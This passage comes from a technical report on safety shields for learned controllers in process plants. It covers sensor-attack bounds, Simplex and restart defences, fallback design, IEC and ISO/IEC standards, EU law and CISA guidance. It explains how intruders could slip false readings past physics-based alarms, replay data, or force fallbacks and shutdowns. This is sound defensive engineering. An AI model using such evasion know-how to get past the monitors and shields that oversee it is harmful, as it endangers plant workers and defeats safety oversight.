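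Another defence is a separate sensor wired directly to the shield, with no network in between. CISA similarly suggests using alternative sensor output where AI actively updates control logic. The wire adds almost no delay, but engineers have to decide what the shield does when the two sensors disagree. For the vessel, the shield could act on the higher reading. An intruder on the network could then not hide a rise in pressure, but could still make the shield intervene by sending a false high reading. Using the higher of two noisy readings would also roughly double the false interventions caused by noise.

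Fawzi and colleagues consider a related design for the whole plant. A local controller uses wired sensors that the attacker cannot reach, while a supervisory system receives readings over vulnerable links. They prove that engineers can tune the local controller so that the supervisory system tolerates as many corrupted sensors as possible, and still choose almost freely how quickly the loop responds.

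### Wider margins and checks against physics

Engineers can widen the shield's margin to cover the error only if the error has a limit and they know what it is. To allow for an error of 0.6 bar, the vessel's shield would have to act at 8.84 bar instead of 9.44. A vessel that now runs at 9.2 bar would have to run at about 8.6 to avoid more false interventions.

A check against physics can provide that limit. The shield predicts each reading from a model of the plant and raises an alarm if the actual reading differs too much. Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, calculated how much error can still get past such an alarm. They studied a barrier filter that relies on an estimate of the plant's state, updated with each reading.

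In their example, the error in the estimate is at most 1.22 in normal operation. If an attacker controls all the sensors but avoids the alarm, the limit rises to 19.37, about 16 times as large. In simulation, a filter designed for the smaller error let the attacked system settle well outside its safe region. A filter designed for the larger error kept it safe, but such a wide margin can make control much worse.

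A more sensitive alarm only partly reduces the error an attack can cause. Stafström and colleagues had set the alarm threshold just high enough to avoid all false alarms. Even an alarm that allowed almost no difference would leave a possible error of about 5, because the false readings stop the estimate from tracking the real plant. In tests on 1,000 random systems, they could often lower the threshold by a quarter without many more false alarms. In the example, this would reduce the largest error to about 15.8. They also designed an estimator that limits the error an attack can cause, but it usually increases the largest possible error in normal operation.

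The same problem would affect the vessel. Suppose its shield predicts the pressure every half-second and corrects its estimate by a fifth of the difference between the reading and the prediction. An alarm sounds if the difference exceeds 0.3 bar, a threshold that noise alone would cross less than once a year. If every reading is slightly less than 0.3 bar below the prediction, the estimate drifts down by about 0.06 bar at each step. After 5 seconds it is about 0.6 bar too low, without the alarm having sounded. With the alarm set at 0.15 bar, the same error would take 10 seconds to build up, but noise would cause more than 250,000 false alarms a year.

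In this simple model, nothing pulls the pressure back to a particular value, so the error can keep growing. Stafström and colleagues prove that the error has a limit only if the plant is stable without help from the attacked signals. For other plants, they recommend a local controller that stabilises the process. No fixed margin would protect the vessel from this attack, so it would need a trustworthy second measurement.

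Checks against physics can also accept replayed data, because, as Cibin and colleagues note, readings recorded during normal operation fit the physical model. Substation readings follow a regular schedule, so their own method learns the usual pattern of arrival times and drops messages that do not fit. It handled more than 100,000 messages a second, with almost no false alarms when there was no attack. They tested it in two laboratories and at the Belgian grid operator Elia. The method depends on regular traffic, so it would be less useful for messages that a device sends only when something happens.

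### How many sensors can be wrong

With enough sensors, a shield can work out the plant's state even if some readings are false. Suppose four sensors measure the vessel's pressure, two reading 9 bar and two reading 10. If an intruder may have corrupted any two of them, no calculation can determine which pair is right. With five sensors and two corrupted, the three correct readings match, so the shield can use the majority value.

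Fawzi and colleagues prove the general limit. To recover the state despite q corrupted sensors, any two different states must produce different readings on more than 2q sensors over the period observed. Otherwise, the attacker could corrupt half of the sensors that differ, and the readings would fit both states equally well. The number of corrupted sensors must therefore be less than half the total. With p sensors, the most that any method can tolerate is:

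⌈p/2 − 1⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The limit is one corrupted sensor out of three or four, two out of five or six, and five out of eleven. For almost all linear systems, this limit can be reached once the number of samples equals the number of state variables. The sensors don't all have to measure the same quantity, because the model relates temperatures and flows to pressure. The proof assumes that the model is exact and the uncorrupted sensors have no noise.

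Fawzi and colleagues assume the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015) proves the same limit for attacks that move from one set of sensors to another.

The calculation can take too long for a shield. The exact method finds the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain the readings, which is an NP-hard problem, so no known method solves every large case quickly. With 11 sensors, 5 of them corrupted, there are 462 possible sets. With 21 sensors, 10 of them corrupted, there are 352,716. If each set took 0.1 milliseconds to check, checking them all would take about 46 milliseconds in the first case and 35 seconds in the second. A delay of 46 milliseconds would reduce the compressor's flow range by almost 5 points, and 35 seconds would be far too long even for the vessel.

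A shield can sometimes keep a system safe without knowing its exact state. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that calculates a command that is safe for every state the readings could indicate. A faster version also allows for some states that the readings rule out, which makes it more cautious but avoids testing every combination of sensors. In a simulation with 5 of 11 sensors corrupted, the faster version kept an unstable system within its limits, with corrections that were larger than the exact method's but comparable.

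*Secure Safety Filter* applies the same idea to the drone and allows for measurement noise. With one of eight signals corrupted, the attack-tolerant filter kept the drone inside the area, or brought it back, in all four tests. However, the second set of signals in the hardware tests was a copy of the first, so these tests did not show how well the method works with independent sensors. If no command was safe for every possible state, the filter commanded the drone to stop, which is not an option for a reactor.

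These methods also assume that corrupting one sensor does not corrupt the others. Eleven sensors that send their readings through one gateway give little protection against an intruder who controls the gateway.

### Simplex designs that distrust the computer

Early Simplex designs ran the decision module and the fallback controller as programs on the main computer. An intruder who controlled the operating system could therefore disable both. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) puts both on a separate programmable chip that the main computer cannot change.

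The chip also measures how long the main control program takes to run. In a test with an inverted pendulum, one run normally took 4.8 to 5.4 microseconds, and the chip accepted 4.6 to 5.7. When added code made the program run too long, this triggered the fallback within 5.7 microseconds. Ordinary Simplex, which monitors only the physical system, took 10 or 100 milliseconds (the paper gives both figures).

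This method suits simple programs with steady running times. The learned controller for the fusion experiment sometimes took seven times as long as usual, so the extra time used by malicious code could fall within its normal variation. The method also cannot detect false readings, because the program runs normally on false data. Mohan and colleagues note that Simplex protects only against dangers the engineers have identified. The Stuxnet malware damaged motors by changing their speed, and a decision module that did not check motor speed would have allowed the attack.

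Another approach is to restart the computer regularly and reload clean software from memory that an intruder cannot alter. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, use this cycle:

1. After a restart, the computer keeps its network connections off and runs only a safety controller.
2. It calculates how long the plant would stay safe and recoverable if an intruder took full control.
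3. It sets a separate hardware timer to force the next restart within that time. The timer accepts only one setting per cycle.
4. It turns on the network and the main controller until the timer runs out.

If the plant is too close to a limit, the safety controller keeps running until there is enough time for a normal period of operation.

Restarts leave the main controller available for less of the time when the plant can become unsafe quickly. A small laboratory helicopter could run for at most 1.23 seconds between restarts, and its main controller was available 64.3 per cent of the time. A simulated warehouse heating system could run for up to 6,235 seconds between restarts, and its main controller was available 99.9 per cent of the time.

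The vessel's timing is closer to the helicopter's. At its fastest rise, the pressure goes from 9.2 bar to the trip point in 4 seconds. Closing the inlet takes 2 seconds, and a restart as fast as the helicopter's would take 0.39 seconds. This leaves about 1.6 seconds of normal operation per cycle, so the main controller would be available at most 80 per cent of the time. If the restart took 10 seconds, as Abdi and colleagues assume for the warehouse, the method would not work at this pressure.

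A restart also leaves the original software flaw in place, so the intruder may get back in. Abdi and colleagues give an example in which regular restarts make damage more likely for a time, because attacks are most likely to succeed soon after the system starts. Their safety guarantee assumes correct sensors and working actuators, and their method does not protect against attacks that block the network.

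### Commands that do not arrive

An intruder between the shield and the valve could change or block a safe command after the shield sends it. The best protection is to put the shield in the same controller as the valve output, so every command passes through the shield last. Stafström and colleagues note that a local barrier filter can protect the plant even when other parts of the control system are spread over a network.

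A position sensor on the valve can show whether it has closed, but the reading may come too late. If the vessel's shield acts at 9.44 bar and then waits the full 2 seconds for the valve, the pressure may be near 10 bar by the time the shield detects that the valve has not moved. That leaves no time for a second attempt, so the SIS has to act. The shield would need a larger margin to have time to try a different valve.

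### Forcing the fallback

Many of these defences respond to doubtful data by switching to the fallback controller or shutting down, which helps an attacker who only wants to stop production. If the plant always shuts down when readings stop, the attacker can shut it down at any time by blocking them. This requires no key, and authentication cannot restore a missing message.

Repeated shutdowns are also dangerous. At the rate given earlier of one serious accident per 100,000 restarts, an attacker who forced one shutdown a week would cause an average of 0.00052 serious accidents a year.

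When readings stop, the shield can sometimes wait before acting. If the last genuine reading was 9 bar, the pressure takes at least 2.2 seconds to reach 9.44 bar, so the shield can wait that long for another message. At 8.5 bar, it can wait 4.7 seconds. The compressor's shield must act 21 points above the surge limit, so if the compressor is running 30 points above the limit, the shield can wait only 90 milliseconds.

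After that, the plant can switch to a less efficient mode instead of shutting down. For example, a conventional controller with a hardwired sensor could keep the vessel running at a lower pressure. The attacker could then reduce efficiency but not stop production, as long as the conventional controller does not need the blocked network. CISA recommends that AI systems fail "gracefully without disrupting critical operations". It also recommends that plants add the new failure states, including ways to bypass the AI, to their safety and incident procedures.

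The shield also needs a signal when its data becomes unreliable. Zheng and colleagues recommend writing down assumptions such as sensor quality and maximum delay, and having a component report "unknown" or a degraded status when those assumptions no longer hold. The shield can start its waiting period as soon as it receives "unknown", but it may continue operating normally if it receives an old value that looks current.

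### When the controller, shield and SIS share parts

A common-cause failure occurs when one fault or attack disables several protections at once. Sharing a sensor can lead to one. If the SIS has its own sensor, the attack that makes the reading 0.6 bar too low causes a shutdown at 10 bar. If the SIS uses the false reading too, it trips only when the true pressure is 10.6 bar. In the earlier design, the SIS takes 8 seconds to respond, during which the pressure can rise by another 1.6 bar, to 12.2 bar. That is above the vessel's limit of 12 bar, and only the mechanical relief valve would then protect the vessel.

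Heavy traffic on a shared network may simultaneously delay the learned controller's commands, keep readings from reaching the shield and trip the watchdog on the SIS link. If the fallback controller uses the same network, it may also be unavailable when the shield has to switch to it.

Separate computers can also share hardware. In the S3A tests, the protective chip communicated with the main computer over a data bus shared with other devices, and some control runs took much longer than usual. The long delays disappeared when the researchers switched off communication with the chip. They recommend a more predictable bus for a real plant.

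A single engineering workstation that configures all three systems is another shared part. An intruder there could change the learned controller, raise the shield's limit and disable the SIS trip. The Triton attack suggests that disabling the trip may be possible.

### The shield and authentication depend on each other

The shield can't rely on its readings unless they are authenticated, but authentication takes up some of the time the shield has to act. At the speeds given earlier for the Raspberry Pi 2, protecting one reading and one command with MACs would reduce the compressor's flow range by only 0.02 points, while RSA signatures would reduce it by 2 to 2.4 points.

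Authentication causes a larger problem when it fails. If a key expires, the shield rejects genuine readings and can no longer determine the state of the plant. The compressor's 90 milliseconds would run out long before anyone could replace the key. Accepting readings without authentication would keep the learned controller running, but an intruder could then supply false ones. A fallback controller with its own hardwired sensor avoids this choice because it needs neither the key nor the network.

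## What standards and law require of a shield, before use and after changes

A safety case is the documented argument that a plant's risks are acceptable. When an owner adds a shield, the safety case must state how much the shield reduces risk. If the owner claims no reduction, the safety instrumented system (SIS) must be good enough without the shield. If the owner claims some reduction, the shield must pass the same tests as any other layer of protection, and engineers must repeat those tests after any change that could affect the result.

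### When a shield counts as a layer of protection

IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 give credit only to layers that are independent and reliable. A layer is independent if the fault that causes the danger cannot also disable the layer. Engineers therefore look for shared components, power supplies and maintenance procedures. A layer is reliable if evidence supports the owner's claimed probability of failure. In common practice, a layer must also reduce the risk at least tenfold to count.

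A learned controller is part of the basic process control system (BPCS), and so is a shield that runs on the same equipment. IEC 61511 limits what an owner can claim for a BPCS that does not meet the standard's requirements for safety systems:

- The owner cannot assume that it fails dangerously less than once per 100,000 hours, or about once every 11 years.
- A protective function in the BPCS can reduce the calculated risk by a factor of 10 at most.
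- If a BPCS failure causes the demand, only one protective function in the BPCS can count against it, and that function must be separate from the part that failed.

Since a layer must also achieve at least a factor of 10, an ordinary shield gets a credit of either 10 or nothing. To claim more, engineers have to build the shield to IEC 61511, with a safety integrity level (SIL), regular tests and a functional safety assessment. This is routine for a shield that compares one pressure with one limit, and the result is in effect a second trip with a lower trip point. A predictive filter would be much harder to approve, because engineers would have to justify its optimiser, plant model and computing time.

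For security, the best place for the shield is in the same controller as the valve output, but this conflicts with the separation rule. A fault in that controller could open the valve and disable the shield at the same time. To earn credit, the vessel's shield would need its own processor, its own sensor, and its own way to close the inlet, such as a separate solenoid that cuts off the valve's air supply.

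### What the credit is worth

Suppose ordinary control causes one demand on the safety instrumented system (SIS) every ten years, and the SIS fails once in 100 demands. The hazard rate is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year. If a learned controller runs closer to the limits and causes one demand a year, the hazard rate rises to 0.01 a year. An independent shield that stops nine in ten of those demands brings it back to 0.001.

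A shield that shares the controller's sensor may achieve much less, because one false reading can mislead both. Let c be the share of demands that start with this sensor. The shield misses all of them, and one in ten of the rest:

hazard rate = 0.01 × (c + 0.1 × (1 − c))

| Share of demands caused by the shared sensor | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.0019 |
| 25% | 0.0033 |
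| 50% | 0.0055 |

Even if the sensor causes only one demand in ten, the hazard rate nearly doubles.

The shield can also cause demands. In the earlier example, the vessel's shield intervened falsely about 63 times a year. If one false intervention in 500 disturbed the plant enough to trip the SIS, the shield would add 0.126 demands a year, and the hazard rate would be about 0.0023 a year even with an independent sensor. IEC 61508 covers this problem. According to *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a book chapter on the security clauses of both standards, IEC 61508 includes a note that engineers should consider whether a safety function could create a new hazard when it acts, with or without a real demand.

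The earlier estimate of one pressure vessel burst in a million years relied partly on an alarm, and alarms usually run through the BPCS. If a learned controller raised dangerous control failures from one in ten years to one a year, the estimate would become one burst in 100,000 years. A shield in the BPCS would not improve this figure, because the owner can count only one BPCS function and the alarm is already counted. To count both, the owner would have to move either the alarm or the shield to a separate system.

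These calculations are valid only while demands are rare. The same book chapter describes a reactor that overheats about once a year until an intruder makes it overheat every day. If the SIS develops a hidden fault 0.02 times a year, which gives an average failure probability of 0.01 with yearly tests, an accident follows within a day of each fault, so the accident rate is about 0.02 a year. This is 20 times the original 0.001. Multiplying 365 demands by 0.01 would give 3.65 accidents a year, which is far too high because an SIS that works today will very probably work tomorrow. The chapter adds that daily overheating could shorten the reactor's life enough to invalidate the safety analysis.

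The owner also needs evidence for the figures. At 95 per cent confidence, the four trouble-free years at Yokkaichi are compatible with up to 0.75 dangerous errors a year. Supporting a rate of 0.1 a year at the same confidence would take 30 years without an error. To show that a shield stops at least nine dangerous commands in ten, engineers would need to see it stop 29 in a row. If dangerous commands arise once a year, that would take about 29 years, so engineers would have to use simulated or deliberately injected commands. Repeating one test 29 times would prove little, since a deterministic shield gives the same answer each time. The tests have to be a fair sample of the dangerous situations the plant could face.

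### Three ways to use learning near a safety function

| Arrangement | Hazard rate in the example | What the owner must show |
|---|---|---|
| Shield without credit, unchanged SIS | 0.01 a year | The plant can accept the higher demand rate |
| Shield with credit, unchanged SIS | 0.001 a year | The shield is independent and stops nine demands in ten |
| Learned component inside the safety function | Depends on how often the component fails | The component will trip the plant when needed |

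A shield is easiest to approve when the safety case takes no credit for it, because a fault in the shield then cannot make the plant less safe than the case assumes, as long as its interventions do not add many demands on the SIS. Without that credit, however, an owner who needs a hazard rate of 0.001 needs an SIS that fails only once in 1,000 demands instead of once in 100. The owner cannot avoid this by using a demand rate measured with the shield running, because that rate already includes the shield's effect.

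A shield with credit may be cheaper than a better SIS, but the owner has to keep the shield independent for as long as the plant runs. For example, an engineer who later saves money by connecting the shield to the controller's sensor removes the basis for the credit.

The third arrangement is the hardest to justify. A conventional trip compares a measurement with a fixed number, so engineers can test it completely. A neural network that decides when to trip has far more possible inputs than anyone can test, and demands are too rare for operating experience to make up for the missing tests. An owner might still want one for a danger that no single measurement reveals. It would be safer to let the network add trips to those of the conventional SIS but never block the SIS's own trips. The network's mistakes would then cause spurious trips, but the conventional trips would remain as reliable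 as before.

### How ISO and IEC classify these uses

The main international document on the subject is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions for equipment that AI controls, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. As a technical report, it gives information but sets no requirements.

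The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical edition, gives an example of a classification by usage level:

| Level | Use of AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, with automatic decisions | A network that decides when to trip |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automatic decisions | A network that looks for faulty SIS sensors |
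| B1 and B2 | Only during development of the safety system | A language model that proposes trip rules |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A learned controller that changes the demand rate |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | An energy forecast on an isolated computer |

The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra verification. According to the report, no suitable methods are known for class III at any level from A1 to C. One product can contain several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network can be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

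A shield made of fixed comparisons or a precomputed table is ordinary software, so the existing standards apply to it. If a neural network replaces the calculation, as in one of the tests by Wabersich and colleagues, the shield falls into class II at best, and the owner has to verify two learned components instead of one.

The learned controller probably belongs at level C, because the report's example for that level is AI that changes the demand rate on a safety system. An owner might argue for level D, where the report accepts "sufficient segregation and behaviour control" as grounds for ignoring the AI. That argument would be hard to defend if the hazard calculation depended on how often the controller made dangerous errors. The choice of level affects retraining, because the report's example allows learning during operation only at level D.

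TR 5469 is also cautious about human supervisors. It gives the example of a driver who takes over from an automated car because he doesn't know the road is icy and can't understand why the car is going so slowly. The operators at Yokkaichi who wanted to stop the AI faced a similar problem, since its unfamiliar valve movements could have been a mistake or a better way to run the column.

A follow-up series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to go further. BSI reports that AI and functional safety committees are developing it together. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice, part 1 contains requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes part 2 as guidance. Part 3 contains examples and general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. The latest step listed for ISO/IEC's *Artificial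 intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* is a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Committee drafts can still change, so suppliers should not yet treat the examples as settled.

### Security duties in the safety standards

The two general safety standards differ in how firmly they require security analysis. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* quotes IEC 61508, under which engineers "should" analyse security threats if malicious action is reasonably foreseeable. IEC 61511 makes a security risk assessment of the SIS mandatory. The assessment must describe the devices it covers, which can include the BPCS and anything else connected to the SIS. A shield that takes readings from the SIS or sends it trip requests would therefore belong in the assessment.

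IEC 61511 also requires access protection for changes to the SIS program, bypasses and diagnostic functions. The chapter, apparently written in 2017, argues that these clauses do not prevent common weaknesses such as default passwords, forgotten Internet connections and infected software updates. It notes that the standard does not specify who should have access, so plants also need a security standard such as IEC 62443. Similarly, a proof of a shield's logic and a good SIL would not determine who can change the shield's limits.

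### European law

Two European Union laws also affect learned controllers and shields. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers machines such as the compressor, as well as safety components sold separately. If a safety component uses machine learning and has "self-evolving behaviour", an independent body has to assess it before sale. This requirement covers a shield that keeps learning, but not one with fixed rules. The wording is less clear about a network that engineers train once and then freeze.

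For security, the regulation also requires manufacturers to protect safety software against accidental and deliberate corruption. The machine must keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components of products that already need independent assessment under laws such as the Machinery Regulation, or safety components used in managing critical infrastructure, including supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Safety components include parts whose failure endangers people or property, so the term may cover a learned controller as well as a learned shield. The Act's preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity. A learned detector that looks for intruders on a plant network would therefore usually fall outside these rules, even though it could block a safety message.

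The original start dates were 2 August 2026 for infrastructure and 2 August 2027 for product components. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Owners should check the text in force before relying on either pair.

Both laws make it easier to change a system in ways the manufacturer planned. Under the AI Act, a system that keeps learning needs no new assessment for changes that its provider defined in advance and included in the first assessment. Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties. A change counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates risks that need new protective measures. A supplier that wants customers to retrain a controller should therefore define the permitted changes before the sale.

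### The December 2025 guidance

The guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA and its partner agencies is voluntary, but it addresses active control by AI more directly than the laws do. It advises owners to limit such control when no human is in the loop, for safety and because AI may not respond in time. It also warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

An operator cannot approve every command in the example plants, because the vessel allows only seconds to respond and the compressor only a fraction of a second. People can instead approve the range of permitted commands, large setpoint changes and each new version of the controller. The guidance is compatible with this arrangement, since it suggests safety thresholds and alternative sensors as points where a person can intervene.

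CISA recommends that every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should also set thresholds for switching back. Suppose the safety case assumes at most one dangerous command a year on average. If the rate were exactly one a year, about 8 per cent of years would have three or more by chance, and about 2 per cent would have four or more. A rule that returns the plant to conventional control after the fourth dangerous command in a year would therefore seldom trigger if the assumption were true.

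Manual control is a weak fallback if nobody has practised it. The guidance warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Regular periods without the AI would test the fallback and give operators practice.

Under the guidance, owners should test AI systems for latency and compatibility, as they would any new control equipment. Testing can start with simple simulations, then move to realistic systems with real hardware, and only then to the running plant. Tests of a shield need to include the slowest cases, such as a busy network, a failed optimiser or a restart.

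The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can produce plausible but false information. This objection is separate from the models' slowness, so a faster model would not remove it. The agencies also note that most AI standards suit office systems better than industrial plants, and that AI may not meet the requirements for safety certification.

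### Patches and the tested version

Security staff want to patch a flaw soon after it is discovered, but a safety approval applies to the version that engineers tested. IEC 61511 requires engineers to analyse a change's effect on the SIS before they make the change, and then to repeat the affected design and test steps. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* also quotes a rule that only a controlled process, with security measures such as authentication, may enable write access to the SIS.

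This caution is justified. Suppose one untested patch in 100 disables a safety function without symptoms, and the fault remains until the next yearly test. A single patch just after the yearly test adds 0.01 to the average probability of failure on demand, which doubles the example's original 0.01. Twelve monthly patches instead add about 0.065, bringing the total to 0.075, near the upper limit of SIL 1. Testing the function after each patch would remove most of this extra risk, but a full test may require a shutdown.

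Waiting is risky too, because attackers may learn of the flaw at the same time as the owner. CISA's zero-trust guide discourages patching outside maintenance windows unless the risk of exploitation and its impact are unusually high. It recommends more frequent patches for remote-access systems and devices at the edge of the network, which intruders are likely to reach first. Plants with redundant equipment can use it to install updates with little disruption.

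If a patch has to wait, the guide suggests isolating the vulnerable system, monitoring it more closely or using a "virtual patch", a network defence that blocks attempts to exploit the flaw. A virtual patch leaves the tested software unchanged, but it is often an inline filter, so engineers must still test its effect on the safety function.

From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will also require manufacturers of most connected products to fix security flaws without delay. Where technically feasible, they must supply security updates separately from new features. This makes the updates easier to approve, since engineers do not have to assess changes unrelated to the flaw.

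A shield can help owners patch the learned controller quickly. If the two run on separate computers, and the shield's guarantee holds for any command the controller sends, staff can update the controller's computer without changing the approved shield. Patches to the shield's own computer need more care because they can slow the shield even if they don't change its program. One of the neural networks that Hartmann and colleagues timed finished 8 microseconds before its deadline. A shield with that margin could miss its deadline if an operating system update added 10 microseconds to its running time.

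### Changes a fixed shield can absorb

A patch usually aims to remove a flaw and leave everything else unchanged, whereas retraining deliberately changes the controller's behaviour, and its effects are hard to confine. According to TR 5469, training data added to reduce one risk can affect how the model handles others. Engineers therefore need to retest more than the situation they meant to improve.

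A shield whose guarantee does not depend on the controller removes much of this work:

| Change | Does the shield's guarantee still hold? | What engineers need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained controller with the same inputs and outputs | Yes | How often it causes necessary and false interventions |
| New key for authenticated readings | Yes, if the readings keep arriving | The changeover procedure |
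| Patch or new processor for the shield | Only if its outputs and time limit are unchanged | Worst-case execution time and all outputs |
| Replacement sensor or valve | Only if it is as accurate and as fast | Sensor error and valve closing time |
| New feed line to the vessel | No, if the pressure can rise faster | The plant model and the intervention point |
| New fallback controller | No | The states from which it can recover |
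| Updated plant model in the shield | Only if new evidence supports the model | The intervention point and the proof |

Retraining can still affect the hazard calculation. In the example, a new controller that made two dangerous errors a year instead of one would double the hazard rate, even with the same shield. A new controller could also cause more false interventions without making any dangerous errors, for example by running the vessel closer to the intervention point. The safety case should therefore set limits on both rates, and a new version that exceeds either one should not go into service.

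Updating the plant model changes the shield itself. The vessel's shield assumes that pressure rises by at most 0.2 bar per second, so it acts at 9.44 bar. Suppose an engineer lowers this figure to 0.15 based on recent data. The shield then acts at 10 − 0.15 × 2.8 = 9.58 bar. If the recent data missed the fastest rise and the pressure can still climb by 0.2 bar per second, it may reach 10.14 bar and trip the SIS.

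A change in the cautious direction is easier to approve but restricts operation. With a figure of 0.25, the shield would act at 9.3 bar. At an operating pressure of 9.2 bar, noise would push about one reading in 44 above that point, so the vessel would have to run at a lower pressure. Engineers could approve a range of cautious settings in advance and require a new review for any setting that relaxes the limits.

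The safety case can also go out of date without a software change. TR 5469 gives the example of a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage, which can make a learned model less accurate. Seasonal changes can have the same effect. For the vessel, engineers could log the fastest pressure rise and reopen the case if it exceeds 0.2 bar per second. Drift in the learned controller matters less as long as the shield's assumptions hold, but it may raise the demand rate.

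Owners also need to know when a supplier changes the model. CISA advises them to negotiate contracts that require suppliers to disclose AI features and let the operator disable them, and to ask suppliers to report any sign that the AI could act inappropriately. Without such terms, a routine product update could replace the controller before the owner has tested the new version.

### Learning while the plant runs

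Neural Simplex, designed by Phan and colleagues, retrains the learned controller during operation. After the decision module switches to the fallback controller, the learned controller keeps proposing commands that do not reach the plant. A simulation predicts what each command would have done. The training program penalises commands that would have led to an unrecoverable state and otherwise rewards good performance. The decision module and the fallback controller stay fixed, so the safety guarantee does not depend on what the learned controller learns.

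The training program also adds random variations to the proposed commands to explore more possibilities, but only in the simulation. This avoids a danger that TR 5469 describes, in which a learning system tries random actions while still connected to a hazardous process.

Phan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among obstacles. The rover started from 10,000 random positions, and the fallback took over in 456 of the runs, which produced about 71,000 updates. They then tested four versions of the controller by themselves on the same 1,000 starting positions:

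| Updates | Would have needed the fallback | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Retraining in operation also worked better than continuing the original training, even with 3 million additional samples. The retraining concentrated on the situations the rover met. In a second test, on a simulated insulin pump with a deliberately undertrained controller, the fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

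These results are good evidence that retraining can reduce the demands on a fallback. But partway through retraining, after 20,000 updates, the rover's controller ran out of time more often than the original and had a lower average score. A plant that retrained continuously would have to use such intermediate versions. The tests also used an accurate model of the equipment, and Phan and colleagues left differences between the model and the real system to future work. An error in the model could cause mistakes in both the retraining and the decision module.

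Continuous improvement also makes approval harder. ISO/IEC warns that it undermines verification because the system's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. If a learned controller belongs at level C, TR 5469 does not allow it to learn during operation. An accident would also be difficult to investigate without a record of which of the 71,000 versions was running.

A plant could instead collect training samples during operation and retrain a copy of the controller on a separate computer. Engineers would test the copy, let it propose commands alongside the current controller, and install it during a maintenance window, keeping the old version as a backup. This would delay the improvement by weeks or months, but engineers would have tested every controller in service. In the rover experiment, a release test that compared the number of runs that timed out would have rejected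 the versions after 20,000 and 50,000 updates and accepted the one after 71,000.

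## Methods for finding and settling conflicts between safety and security

Many projects bring safety and security together only near the end, when few ways to resolve a conflict remain. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess, 2018) describes security engineers who take part from the start but still propose mechanisms with delays that the safety argument cannot accommodate. Methods for finding such conflicts earlier range from checklists to calculations, and each misses some kinds of conflict.

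### A checklist for the lifecycle

Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, list the areas where the two disciplines tend to disagree, from the first requirements to incident response. For each area they set out what safety engineers want and what security engineers want. Some of the entries are easy to overlook:

- A random delay in a cryptographic calculation stops attackers from working out the key by timing it, but safety engineers need a known worst-case execution time.
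- Security staff may let an attack continue so that they can study it, while safety staff want to stop a dangerous event at once.
- Advanced security monitoring relies on AI, which safety standards do not recommend for the most critical systems.
- Safety engineers avoid changing the development tools during a project, which gives attackers years to exploit a flaw in them.

Engineers can turn the list into questions about their own design. The list cannot show whether a particular plant has a conflict, and Menon and Vidalis warn against using it in place of a proper assessment.

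One proposed way to resolve a conflict is to meet either the safety or the security requirement and add a layer of protection for the other. If a shield has to wait months for a patch, for example, a virtual patch can protect it in the meantime. The paper proposing this approach left a case study to future work. The added layer can also cause a new conflict.

### Tracing commands and feedback

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding accidents that can happen even when every component works as designed. Young and Leveson extended it to security in 2013 as STPA-Sec. *Comparison of cybersecurity and functional safety risk assessments* (Malm, Berger and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Finnish research centre VTT, describes how it works. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw the control structure,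 a diagram of which component commands which and what feedback it gets. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous and what could cause that. Engineers use the resulting loss scenarios to write constraints on the design.

For the pressure vessel, the losses are a burst and an unnecessary shutdown. The learned controller sends commands to the shield, which sends them on to the inlet valve. Both receive the pressure reading, and an engineering workstation can change the shield's limits. The table covers one command, the shield's order to close the inlet:

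| What goes wrong | Danger in the vessel | How an intruder could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| No order when the vessel needs one | The pressure rises until the safety instrumented system (SIS) trips | Make the reading too low |
| An order when there is no danger | Production stops, and the restart has its own hazards | Make the reading too high, or block it |
| An order that comes too late | The pressure passes 10 bar before the inlet closes | Delay messages or overload the shield |
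| An order that ends too soon | The inlet reopens while the pressure is still high | Send a false low reading after the inlet closes |

*Conflict Analysis and Resolution of Safety and Security Boundary Conditions* (Agbo and Mehrpouyan, 2022) finds conflicts in such a table using a rule from earlier work by Thomas. Analysts describe each command by its source, its content, whether the source gives it, and the context. A command creates a conflict if giving it and withholding it are both dangerous in the same context.

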